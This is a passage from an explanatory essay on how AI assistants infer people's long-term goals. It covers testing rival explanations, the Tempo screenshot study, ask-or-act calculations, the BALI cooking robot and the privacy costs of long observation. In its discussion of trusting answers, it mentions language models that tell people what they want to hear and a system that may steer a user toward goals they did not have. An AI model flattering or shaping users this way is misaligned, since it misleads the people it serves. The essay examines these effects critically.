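The usual reply is that modest further assumptions are enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope so too. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. The study of false beliefs is encouraging. Its learner assumed that people on the known tasks were trying to do those tasks, and this made its inferences much better than those of the method without known tasks.

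This reply seems correct but incomplete. The theorem rules out inference without assumptions about rationality, which hardly anyone attempts. It leaves open how good the inferences are under a particular set of assumptions. However, it also means that no experiment on behaviour can verify all of those assumptions at once. A designer who reports that a student wants to pass her exam should therefore also report the model's assumptions about her planning.

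### A testing procedure

Before running any test, the designer should write down the rival explanations and what each predicts. The table gives the probability that the student studies on a given evening under four explanations that make the same predictions for ordinary evenings. The student in the last column wants the exam result only if she earns it with her own work, so she would not use a friend's notes.

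| Situation | Enjoys studying | Wants the result | Habit | Wants to earn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Notes make further study unnecessary | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The exam is cancelled | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Noisy neighbours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Offering a shortcut is usually the best first test, because it helps the person if she wants it. If the student wants only the result, each evening after she gets the notes provides an average of 0.46 nats of evidence against the theory that she enjoys studying. Reaching log-odds of 3 then takes about seven evenings instead of the 60 in the earlier example, which leaves much less time for her goal to change. If she refuses the shortcut, the designer should check that she knew about it and trusted it before concluding anything about her goal.

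Offering a shortcut to the result cannot distinguish someone who enjoys studying from someone who wants to earn the result, because both would keep studying. Removing the payoff can distinguish them, but an assistant should not cancel a person's exam as a test. The designer can instead look for cases where the payoff disappeared for other reasons, such as when an exam was cancelled or a job offer stopped depending on the mark. Cancellations that affect everyone are better evidence than such job offers, because students who get these offers may differ from the rest.

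The designer should fit the model to the early part of each plan and test it on the end, with a separate score for the few predictions that depend on the goal. If we instead hold out 20 of the 100 days at random in the example of the boring task, there is an 80% chance that day 100 is not among them, and the boredom model will then look excellent. One person's last day could be a fluke, so testing on the end requires several people or several completed plans.

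The designer should also refit the model with different observation windows, discount factors and assumed rates of goal change. If the inferred goal changes whenever the window gets a month longer, either the person's goal is changing or the earlier windows were too short, and the designer should not present any one of these goals as the person's long-term aim.

The last step is to compare rival models on the entire records of people whose data were not used for fitting. The models should cover a fixed goal, abrupt switches, gradual drift, changes that depend on recent actions, false beliefs and plain habit, all fitted with the same algorithm where possible. A trial comparison on simulated records, as short and incomplete as the real ones, should come first to test whether the procedure can recover the model that generated them. If it can't, its choice on the real data is weak evidence for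 the chosen model.

When two explanations predict the same behaviour in every available test, the learner should keep both. A slightly better score on ordinary evenings does not justify dropping either, since the score may only reflect how well each model predicts her days off.

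## Asking the person and acting on an uncertain goal

When several explanations of a student's behaviour remain after every available test, an assistant can still ask her what she wants. People with different goals tend to give different answers, so her answer can help distinguish between explanations that fit her evenings of study equally well. She can also mention facts that aren't in any log, such as a promise to a parent or a plan to move abroad.

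An answer is also behaviour, so a learner needs a behavioural model to interpret it. Suppose a student who wants a good exam result says so with probability 0.9, and one who just enjoys studying claims to want the result with probability 0.1. The claim then multiplies the odds that the student wants the result by 9, which is more than two evenings of rest after the exam would do. If the second student makes the same claim half the time, because ambition sounds more respectable than enjoying study, the factor is only 1.8, less than a single evening of rest provides. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to answers as well as actions, because the learner has to assume something about how honestly and accurately people describe themselves.

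### From screenshots to long-term goals

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that combines observation with the person's own account. Tempo takes screenshots of someone's everyday computer use and organises them into four levels. The top level is strivings, the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for pursuits that people keep returning to in different parts of their lives.

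| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One thing happening on the screen | Reading a footballer's biography on Wikipedia |
| Action | Consecutive operations with one purpose | Following up a conversation about football |
| Activity | Recurring actions with a shared motive | Managing homesickness through food, music, news and family messages |
| Striving | A lasting pursuit that activities serve | Preserving cultural identity and family ties while living abroad |

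Google's Gemini 3 Flash model does the inference. It transcribes the screenshots, lists the operations and divides them into actions. Tempo records which actions followed one another or overlapped in time, and the model uses these links to propose activities. The model then compares each proposal with the existing activities and decides whether to match, revise, merge or add. It infers strivings similarly, proposing a set and criticising it against 21 checks. One check is whether the person could ever finish the striving, which would make it only a project. An action can serve several activities, and an activity can serve several strivings.

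Before the recording starts, the user answers 12 questions about her roles, a typical weekday, sources of stress, recent changes, and what matters most to her or worries her most in six areas of life. The model reads these answers whenever it makes an inference.

The user can later rewrite a striving or activity, move an activity to another striving, merge two entries, or remove one. Later inferences must respect these edits. Tempo keeps the user's exact wording, and its code blocks any later step that would change or delete it. For example, Tempo had classified some of Sapkota's messages about administrative work as an effort to build a professional community. When Sapkota removed that activity, Tempo moved the underlying actions to a research activity and merged two strivings into one.

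### A week with 14 people

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people, 14 of whom completed the study with enough data. All but one were students or postdoctoral researchers. Tempo ran on their laptops for seven days alongside two simpler versions. One lacked the self-description, and the other lacked both the self-description and the hierarchy, inferring strivings directly from the observations. Participants then rated the results from −3 to +3 without knowing which version had produced them.

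| Mean rating | Neither | Hierarchy only | Hierarchy and self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal: is accurate | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Each goal: matters to me | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Each goal: states an aim, not a method | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Each goal: is an ongoing pattern | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| The set: captures what I am trying to achieve | 0.93 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| The set: shows goals or connections I had not considered | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
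| The set: reflects what matters, not just what I happened to do | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Participants rated the accuracy of the full system's goals 1.25 on average, and they rated 80% of the goals at least 1. The simplest version did no worse, so neither the hierarchy nor the self-description made the goals more accurate.

Adding the self-description to the hierarchy improved the individual goals by 0.29 points across the four ratings, after adjusting for participants and the number of goals (95% interval 0.03 to 0.57). The clearest gain was in whether a goal mattered to the person, but this may be partly circular. The questionnaire had asked participants what mattered most to them, so a system that repeated their answers would score well.

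The hierarchy raised the rating of the whole set by 0.72 points (0.10 to 1.34), although it produced fewer goals. Sapkota and colleagues emphasise that the largest gain was in the rating for whether the set reflected what mattered, which rose from 0.07 to 0.79. But the rating for unexpected goals and connections rose by almost as much, and the rating for what mattered fell to 0.57 when the self-description was added. With 14 participants, such small differences between ratings mean little.

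Some errors came from the self-description. One participant objected that they were not moving into software engineering, and another thought the system had relied too heavily on the questionnaire when interpreting mundane actions. Tempo also merged unrelated activities that looked similar or happened at about the same time. It over-represented work, probably because more of people's work than of their private lives took place on screen. Participants described health and relationships as central to their goals, but little of either appeared in the data.

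A week is also too short to show that a goal lasts. Tempo inferred that one participant was turning a startup from a concept into a working business, but the study did not check whether that person was still pursuing this goal months later. Participants believed their goals were ongoing, which is evidence of persistence, but that belief comes from the same self-knowledge the system was meant to supplement.

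### Correcting an inferred goal

After rating the goals, participants edited them in two interfaces. One showed each goal with its supporting screenshots, and the other, a hierarchical interface, let them open a goal to see its activities, actions and screenshots. The hierarchical interface scored 0.97 points higher across seven ratings of the editing experience. Ratings for understanding why the system had produced a goal rose from 0.00 to 2.14, and those for the usefulness of the evidence rose from 0.79 to 2.50. Participants' confidence that the edited set represented their goals rose less, from 0.57 to 1.29.

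With screenshots alone, people could tell that a goal was wrong but often couldn't tell where the system had made its mistake. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because the hierarchical interface showed goals from the full system and the screenshot interface showed goals from the simplest version. Two participants preferred the screenshots, one of them because that interface was simpler.

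Some participants could reject a goal but couldn't say what should replace it. One wanted the system to suggest several alternatives to choose from. This would make correction easier but also give the system more influence over the answer.

Each participant had only one editing session, at the end of the week, so the study does not show whether binding edits improve later inferences. If a person's goal changes, a binding edit also keeps her old wording in place until she notices, so Sapkota and colleagues suggest asking users to revisit old strivings.

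### Whether to ask or act

Suppose an assistant is 70% confident about a student's goal. Helping is worth +10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 1 and settles the question, after which the assistant can help with whatever goal she names. If $p$ is its confidence, then

$$\text{value of acting} = 10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20, \qquad \text{value of asking} = 10 - 1 = 9$$

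At 70% confidence, acting is worth 1 and asking is worth 9. Acting is better only if $30p - 20 > 9$, which requires a confidence $p$ above 29/30, or about 97%. An assistant that acted on its best guess whenever the expected value was positive would act at any confidence above about 67%, which is far too low a threshold when it can ask.

Horvitz set out this kind of calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that read e-mails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and used it to decide whether to do nothing, ask or go ahead. In Horvitz's version, the question is about one service, so the program has nothing else to offer if the user says no. With the numbers above, asking is then worth $10p - 1$.

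| Confidence in the guess | Act | Ask, then help with the goal she names | Ask, then stop if the guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | 9 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 9 | 4 |
| 70% | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9 | 8.8 |

In the last column's case, the assistant should do nothing below 10% confidence, ask between 10% and 95%, and act above 95%.

Her answer may also be wrong. Suppose there are only two possible goals and she names the right one 90% of the time. If the assistant follows her answer, asking is worth 30 × 0.9 − 20 − 1 = 6, still more than the 1 from acting at 70% confidence. Asking is better than acting immediately as long as she is right more than about 62% of the time, provided that the assistant does nothing when an unreliable answer contradicts its guess.

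A question about a long-term goal is usually well worth asking, because the answer can guide many later decisions. But the answer goes out of date. If the student changes her goal with probability 1/300 each evening, the assistant's confidence in a perfectly reliable answer falls below 97% after about ten evenings. If the probability is 1/3,000, this takes about 100 evenings. In the meantime, the assistant can use her behaviour to decide whether to ask again.

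Besides asking, an assistant can limit the damage from a wrong guess by doing less when the goal is uncertain, as Horvitz recommends. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and left the choice to her. Similarly, an assistant could tell a student that a friend's notes exist without rearranging her timetable around them. Horvitz also found that users wanted more time with longer messages before LookOut offered help, so a badly timed question is more disruptive.

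People's habits of asking partly match this calculation. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants asked about the customer's preference more often when they had no clue to it, especially if the list of drinks was long. In a second experiment, 118 people (after exclusions) imagined a friend asking for something like a pot from the cabinet. On a scale from 0 to 100, their likelihood of asking a question was about 20 points higher when there was some uncertainty, as with two cabinets instead of one. Greater uncertainty, as with three cabinets, did not raise it further, and making mistakes more serious raised it by only 4.5 points. In these imagined cases, people treated any doubt as a reason to ask and gave the stakes much less weight than the calculation does.

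### Systems that ask questions

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system for a robot that helps someone cook. The person gives a loose preference, such as a quick Italian dinner, and starts working. A language model lists the dishes that fit her words and actions, and revises the list after each step. The robot plans a few steps ahead and chooses actions that suit the likely dishes. If several pasta dishes are still plausible, it may ask whether she wants red or white sauce.

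Ghose and colleagues describe the robot as asking when the expected information outweighs the cost of interrupting. The rule they give is slightly different. The robot asks when

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C(t)\log n$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, which measures its current uncertainty. $n$ is the number of plausible goals, and $C(t)$ is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. The robot estimates how much each question would reduce the entropy, but it uses these estimates only to choose which question to ask. It could therefore interrupt even when no question would help much.

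BALI was tested in 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes, which took 23 steps on average. There were three settings. BALI had no list of recipes in the open setting, had the list in the second, and had both the list and many ways of making each dish in the third.

| Setting | Steps with the right goal ranked first, without questions | With questions | Extra steps per session, without questions | With questions |
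|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 57.5% | 75.2% | 4.90 | 4.10 |
| Known recipes | 62.5% | 64.0% | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| Known recipes and methods | 68.4% | 95.0% | 0.12 | 0 |

With a larger language model, the open version with questions reached 78.9% and 3.12 extra steps, asking about two questions per session. Most of the reduction in extra steps came from combining language, actions and planning, since the comparison systems took 11 to 14 extra steps in the open setting. One of them was an early version of the method in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), which infers open-ended goals from conversation alone. It ranked the right goal first 56.7% of the time, almost as often as BALI without questions, but took 13.4 extra steps.

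Ghose and colleagues report that with questions in the open setting, the robot's last wrong guess came on average 6 to 7% of the way through a session. The robot should then have been right at about 93% of steps, but it was right at 75 to 79%. These results conflict unless the timing figures leave out some sessions. The benefit of asking varied between settings, from 1.5 percentage points to almost 27.

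The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Three trials with a real robot involved people from the same research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step. In one trial, it asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and her answer helped it recognise that she was making a salad. However, making a salad takes minutes and the cook already knows her goal, whereas a student may not know why she is studying.

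BALI's rule also ignores the stakes. Two equally likely goals produce the same entropy whether the difference is the colour of a sauce or an ingredient that the person is allergic to. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead compare the best decision available now with the best decision after each possible answer:

$$\text{value of a question} = \sum_y P(y)\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

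Here $y$ is an answer, $a$ is an action and $U$ is the action's utility to the user. The system asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the burden of asking. If a quiet room would help the student equally whether she wants a good exam result or a research career, asking about her goal won't help the assistant decide whether to find her one, however uncertain it is about that goal.

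Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. Their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one comparison that mixed animal guessing with medical diagnosis, it scored 5.01 against the alternative's 3.65 when the penalty per question was 0.05. But with a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, the method would do no worse on average than asking nothing, so the model must have overestimated the value of the answers. The models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate better.

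### Whether to trust answers more than behaviour

Steinhardt and Evans suggested treating the choices people make after careful reflection as a guide to their values. A student who considers her goals on a free afternoon can compare next week with next year, take in facts she usually ignores, and decide without a distraction in front of her. When she concludes that she wants the qualification, she has thought about it more than she does on most evenings. She could also correct a misreading of the syllabus before answering, whereas what she did on past evenings would still reflect the mistake.

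But an assistant usually observes a quick answer to a question it worded itself, rather than a carefully considered choice. Tempo's participants often accepted a goal without checking the evidence because they liked what the goal implied about them. Sapkota and colleagues connect this with two known problems. Language models trained on human feedback tend to tell people what they want to hear, and people tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A study could measure the Barnum effect by having participants rate goals that the system had inferred for somebody else. Most of Tempo's participants were researchers, so many might have recognised themselves in a colleague's goals.

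The system can also give someone a goal they didn't have before. One participant said that Tempo had used descriptions they would never have chosen but should perhaps adopt in future. The participant's agreement doesn't show whether this was a real discovery or the start of a goal that the system had influenced.

People's behaviour can be self-flattering too. During the week of recording, one participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. A learner that treated these records as typical behaviour would also infer the goals of the people the participants wanted to be. The effect seemed to fade for some participants as they forgot about the recording.

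When deciding which long-term goal to serve, a system should give a person's considered answer more weight than a count of what they usually do. Alice's eight idle days are poor evidence that she doesn't care about the paper. Her behaviour is still a better guide than her answer to what she will probably do before the next deadline and what kind of help she will use. Asking also doesn't settle every case, since a smoker in denial, like Bob, may sincerely say that he is happy to smoke.

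An answer is stronger evidence if the person gives it before she sees the assistant's guess, and if the question poses a specific choice. "Would you still study tonight if you already had the notes?" leaves less room for a flattering answer than "Is learning important to you?" The same answer weeks later is further evidence, but ten answers in one evening are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If she says she wants only the notes but keeps studying after she has them, the assistant should mention the discrepancy and let her explain it. It can store her stated goal separately from its own estimate. If she edits the stated goal, the assistant can then work towards the new version while keeping any evidence that it may be out of date.

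### The privacy cost of long observation

Inferring long-term goals seems to require long records, but each extra month of recording can capture more private information. Tempo's screenshots can include messages, medical pages and bank accounts, as well as the words of friends who never agreed to take part. The hierarchy adds a further risk because it combines scattered observations into an account of someone's motives. Sapkota and colleagues consider the hierarchy potentially more sensitive than any single screenshot and think systems should protect it as carefully as a password.

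Tempo lets users pause the recording, exclude applications and delete screenshots. A program on the laptop discards images that appear to contain details such as card numbers, and a second filter blocks information the user seems unlikely to want to share. The study did not measure what these filters removed or missed. Tempo stores its data on the user's machine but sends material to Google's servers for inference. Controls that depend on the user's attention also weaken over time, and one participant forgot the system was running.

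Asking can reduce the need for surveillance. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, three more months of recording would raise the assistant's confidence from 70% to 90%. Acting would then be worth 7, before subtracting for the loss of privacy or the delay, while asking today is worth 9. Questions can be intrusive too. Dong and colleagues argue that users should be able to decline them and that systems should collect as little sensitive information as possible. An assistant deciding whether to pass on some notes does not need to ask about the student's finances.

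Deleting old screenshots would limit the harm from a leak, but it would also remove evidence the person could use to challenge an inference. Keeping short written descriptions of her actions instead may be a reasonable compromise. At least one of Tempo's participants found the descriptions clearer than the screenshots, and they reveal less about what else was on the screen.
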